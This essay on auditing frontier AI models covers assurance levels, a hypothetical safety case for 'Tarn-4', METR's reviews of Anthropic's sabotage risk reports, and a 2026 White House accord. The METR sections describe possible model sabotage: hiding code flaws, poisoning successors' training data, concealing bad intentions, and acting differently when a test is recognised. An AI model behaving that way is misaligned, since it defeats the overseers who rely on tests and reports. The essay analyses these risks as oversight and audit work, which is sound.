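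AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch deception. An auditor who can account for all of Tarn's computing power would notice if Tarn had used a large share of it to train a secret model. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even with AAL-4, others would still have to judge what is acceptable.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

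Nobody appears to have published a complete AAL-2 audit since then, but METR has done parts of one. It has reviewed unredacted versions of Anthropic's risk reports and investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Some tools for higher levels also exist. Before the AALs were published, the open-source group OpenMined had worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on evaluations inside enclaves, though only with small systems not in commercial use.

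### A safety case for Tarn-4

An auditor can check a company's claims more easily if the company writes them all down. In a safety case, the company states a main claim, breaks it into supporting claims, gives evidence for each and explains why they add up. Stelling and colleagues list three common arguments in safety cases for advanced AI: the model lacks a dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

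Tarn's main claim could be that Tarn-4, with its present tools and filters, poses no unacceptable risk of helping a technically able amateur attack critical infrastructure. Tarn would argue that the model performs worse than junior security staff, that attackers couldn't easily improve it, and that it is no more capable when customers use it than it was in the test.

| Supporting claim | Evidence Tarn would need | Which of the six claims |
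|---|---|---|
| Tarn-4 succeeded in 28 per cent of attempts, below the threshold of 40 | The verified test, with hashes, transcripts, repeated attempts and a record of every run | Identity, execution, reporting |
| The exercises are a fair stand-in for attacks on infrastructure | Expert reviews, including dissents, and a trial in which amateurs attack a realistic network with and without the model | Measurement |
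| A determined attacker could not get the model above 40 per cent | Scores at each stage of elicitation, and an outside team's attempt to beat them | Measurement |
| The result holds in customers' hands | Tests with customers' tools, protection of the weights, and monitoring after release | Transfer |
| The remaining risk is tolerable | An estimate of the possible harm and benefits, and a reasoned decision by a named body | Acceptability |

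The verified test supplies the evidence for one of the five rows Tarn needs. A cryptographic proof could make that row almost certain, but the other four would be as doubtful as before.

Setting out the argument also helps critics find its weak points. For example, Tarn-4 solved 53 per cent of the exercises at least once in ten tries. Tarn's comparison would hold if the junior staff solved 70 per cent with ten tries each, but not if they solved 50 per cent. Tarn never gave them the extra tries, so its safety case is incomplete, however carefully an auditor has confirmed the 28 per cent figure.

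If the comparison failed, Tarn could argue instead that its safeguards stop attackers from using the model's ability. OpenAI has to rely on this kind of argument for Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. Evidence about filters, monitoring and the security of the weights then matters far more than the model's score on an ability test.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

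Anthropic has published reports that make arguments of this kind about sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code or poisoning the data used to train its successors. METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to nonpublic material.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and agrees with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, one of which was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. A model penalised for this might keep the intentions and stop mentioning them. An auditor checking test logs against published scores would have had no reason to ask about it. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for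 details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised the argument in its report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but disagreed with much of the reasoning. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests for bad goals. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had followed up with those who first answered positively, which METR thought might have pressured them to change their answers.

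METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore rested partly on evidence that no reviewer could have had before release.

The same review shows how problems in running one experiment can lead reviewers to doubt the rest of a safety case. Anthropic had tested how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. Independent checks on how Anthropic ran its experiments could have reduced the second worry.

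After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. In its second review, METR (2026) maintained its main disagreement, about whether the tests would detect bad goals. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), which concerns the danger of AI taking over AI research, again discusses Anthropic's use of surveys. METR limited that review to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

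In these reviews, METR examined measurement and transfer closely but took much of identity, execution and reporting on trust. In 2025, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind the models, and it interviewed only one employee about the answers to its list. An auditor who verified Tarn's test would leave the opposite gap, in measurement and transfer, so a developer could benefit from commissioning both kinds of review.

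Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review of Opus 4.6. The only change it obtained was a vaguer description of how training had differed between two models, and METR says this did not affect its main conclusions. But readers who see only published reviews can't tell whether a company has blocked a harsher one. METR wants companies to be able to remove only confidential information.

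### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case written over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. An independent adviser endorsed their work without reading the reports.

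The same could happen with AI. The people who write a safety case usually want to release the product, so they tend to look for evidence that supports release. Tarn could put a document in every row of its table, including a memorandum from three sympathetic experts. A regulator who checked only that Tarn had a safety case would again be checking only paperwork.

Haddon-Cave, however, wanted to make safety cases shorter and clearer, not abolish them. A safety case at least commits a company to claims that others can disprove, as METR did with one of Anthropic's assumptions. A certificate that Tarn has a risk-management procedure gives a critic much less to challenge. This benefit depends on a competent reviewer having time to read the case and freedom to publish. Developers can also make the reviewer's job easier. METR asked Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change its conclusion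 if it turned out differently, and to predict which long tasks its model could and couldn't complete.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

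1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended access to other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

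The companies have agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

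The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against, and the companies will apparently write those standards themselves. If Tarn signed the accord and wrote weak standards, its auditor could carry out a compliance review with no adequacy review and truthfully report that the controls met the standards.

It is also unclear how much the auditors will examine. The White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post mentions hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which suggests testing the models, but the accord itself calls only for checking whether the controls work. An auditor could do that by confirming that Tarn ran its cyber test and sent the score to the board, without assessing whether the test was any good. But a signatory could also commission an AAL-2 audit, which would go well beyond most certificates.

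Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could satisfy it with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the auditors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who can audit. Her objection is still sound, given how badly auditors in Gujarat performed when factories chose and paid them. Her proposals would not settle which test to use or what score should count as dangerous.

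### Wording for an audit opinion

Much of the confusion about what an auditor has checked could be avoided in the opinion itself. An opinion on Tarn-4 might read:

> Tarn chose us and paid our fee for this audit. We examined its statement that Tarn-4 succeeded in 126 of 450 attempts (28 per cent) at 45 cyber exercises. We confirmed that the tested model is the one now serving customers, regraded every transcript and repeated 60 attempts. In our opinion, the statement is accurate. We found no undisclosed runs in Tarn's records, but we cannot rule out runs that Tarn did not record. An outside team spent 20 working days trying to improve the score and reached 34 per cent. Tarn's danger threshold is 40 per cent. Two of the three experts we consulted consider the exercises a fair stand-in for attacks on infrastructure. The third disagrees, and we attach her reasons. We did not examine whether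 Tarn-4 behaves differently when it recognises a test, whether customers' tools make it more capable, or whether it is dangerous in other ways. Tarn refused to let us test the version it adapted for a bank and gave no good reason, so our findings may not apply to that version. We give no opinion on whether Tarn-4 is safe or whether its remaining risk is acceptable. This opinion covers only the model, tools and filters listed in the annex. It lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if Tarn changes any of them or anyone shows that the model can score 40 per cent or more.

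The opening paragraph gives reasonable assurance about a narrow statement. The next paragraph reports evidence about measurement without drawing a conclusion from it, so a reader who trusts the dissenting expert can give the score less weight.

The sentence about the bank's version is cautious. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors go further and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, a company could get a better audit opinion by hiding its worst model.

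Tarn can trigger the first condition for lapsing by changing its product, but the danger can also grow without any change. In April, an attacker might publish a better way of prompting Tarn-4, and every hash would still match. The fixed date protects customers if nobody reports the new method. The auditor should also keep the opinion in a public register that shows whether it is still in force, because a customer who downloaded it in March could not otherwise easily learn that it lapsed in April.
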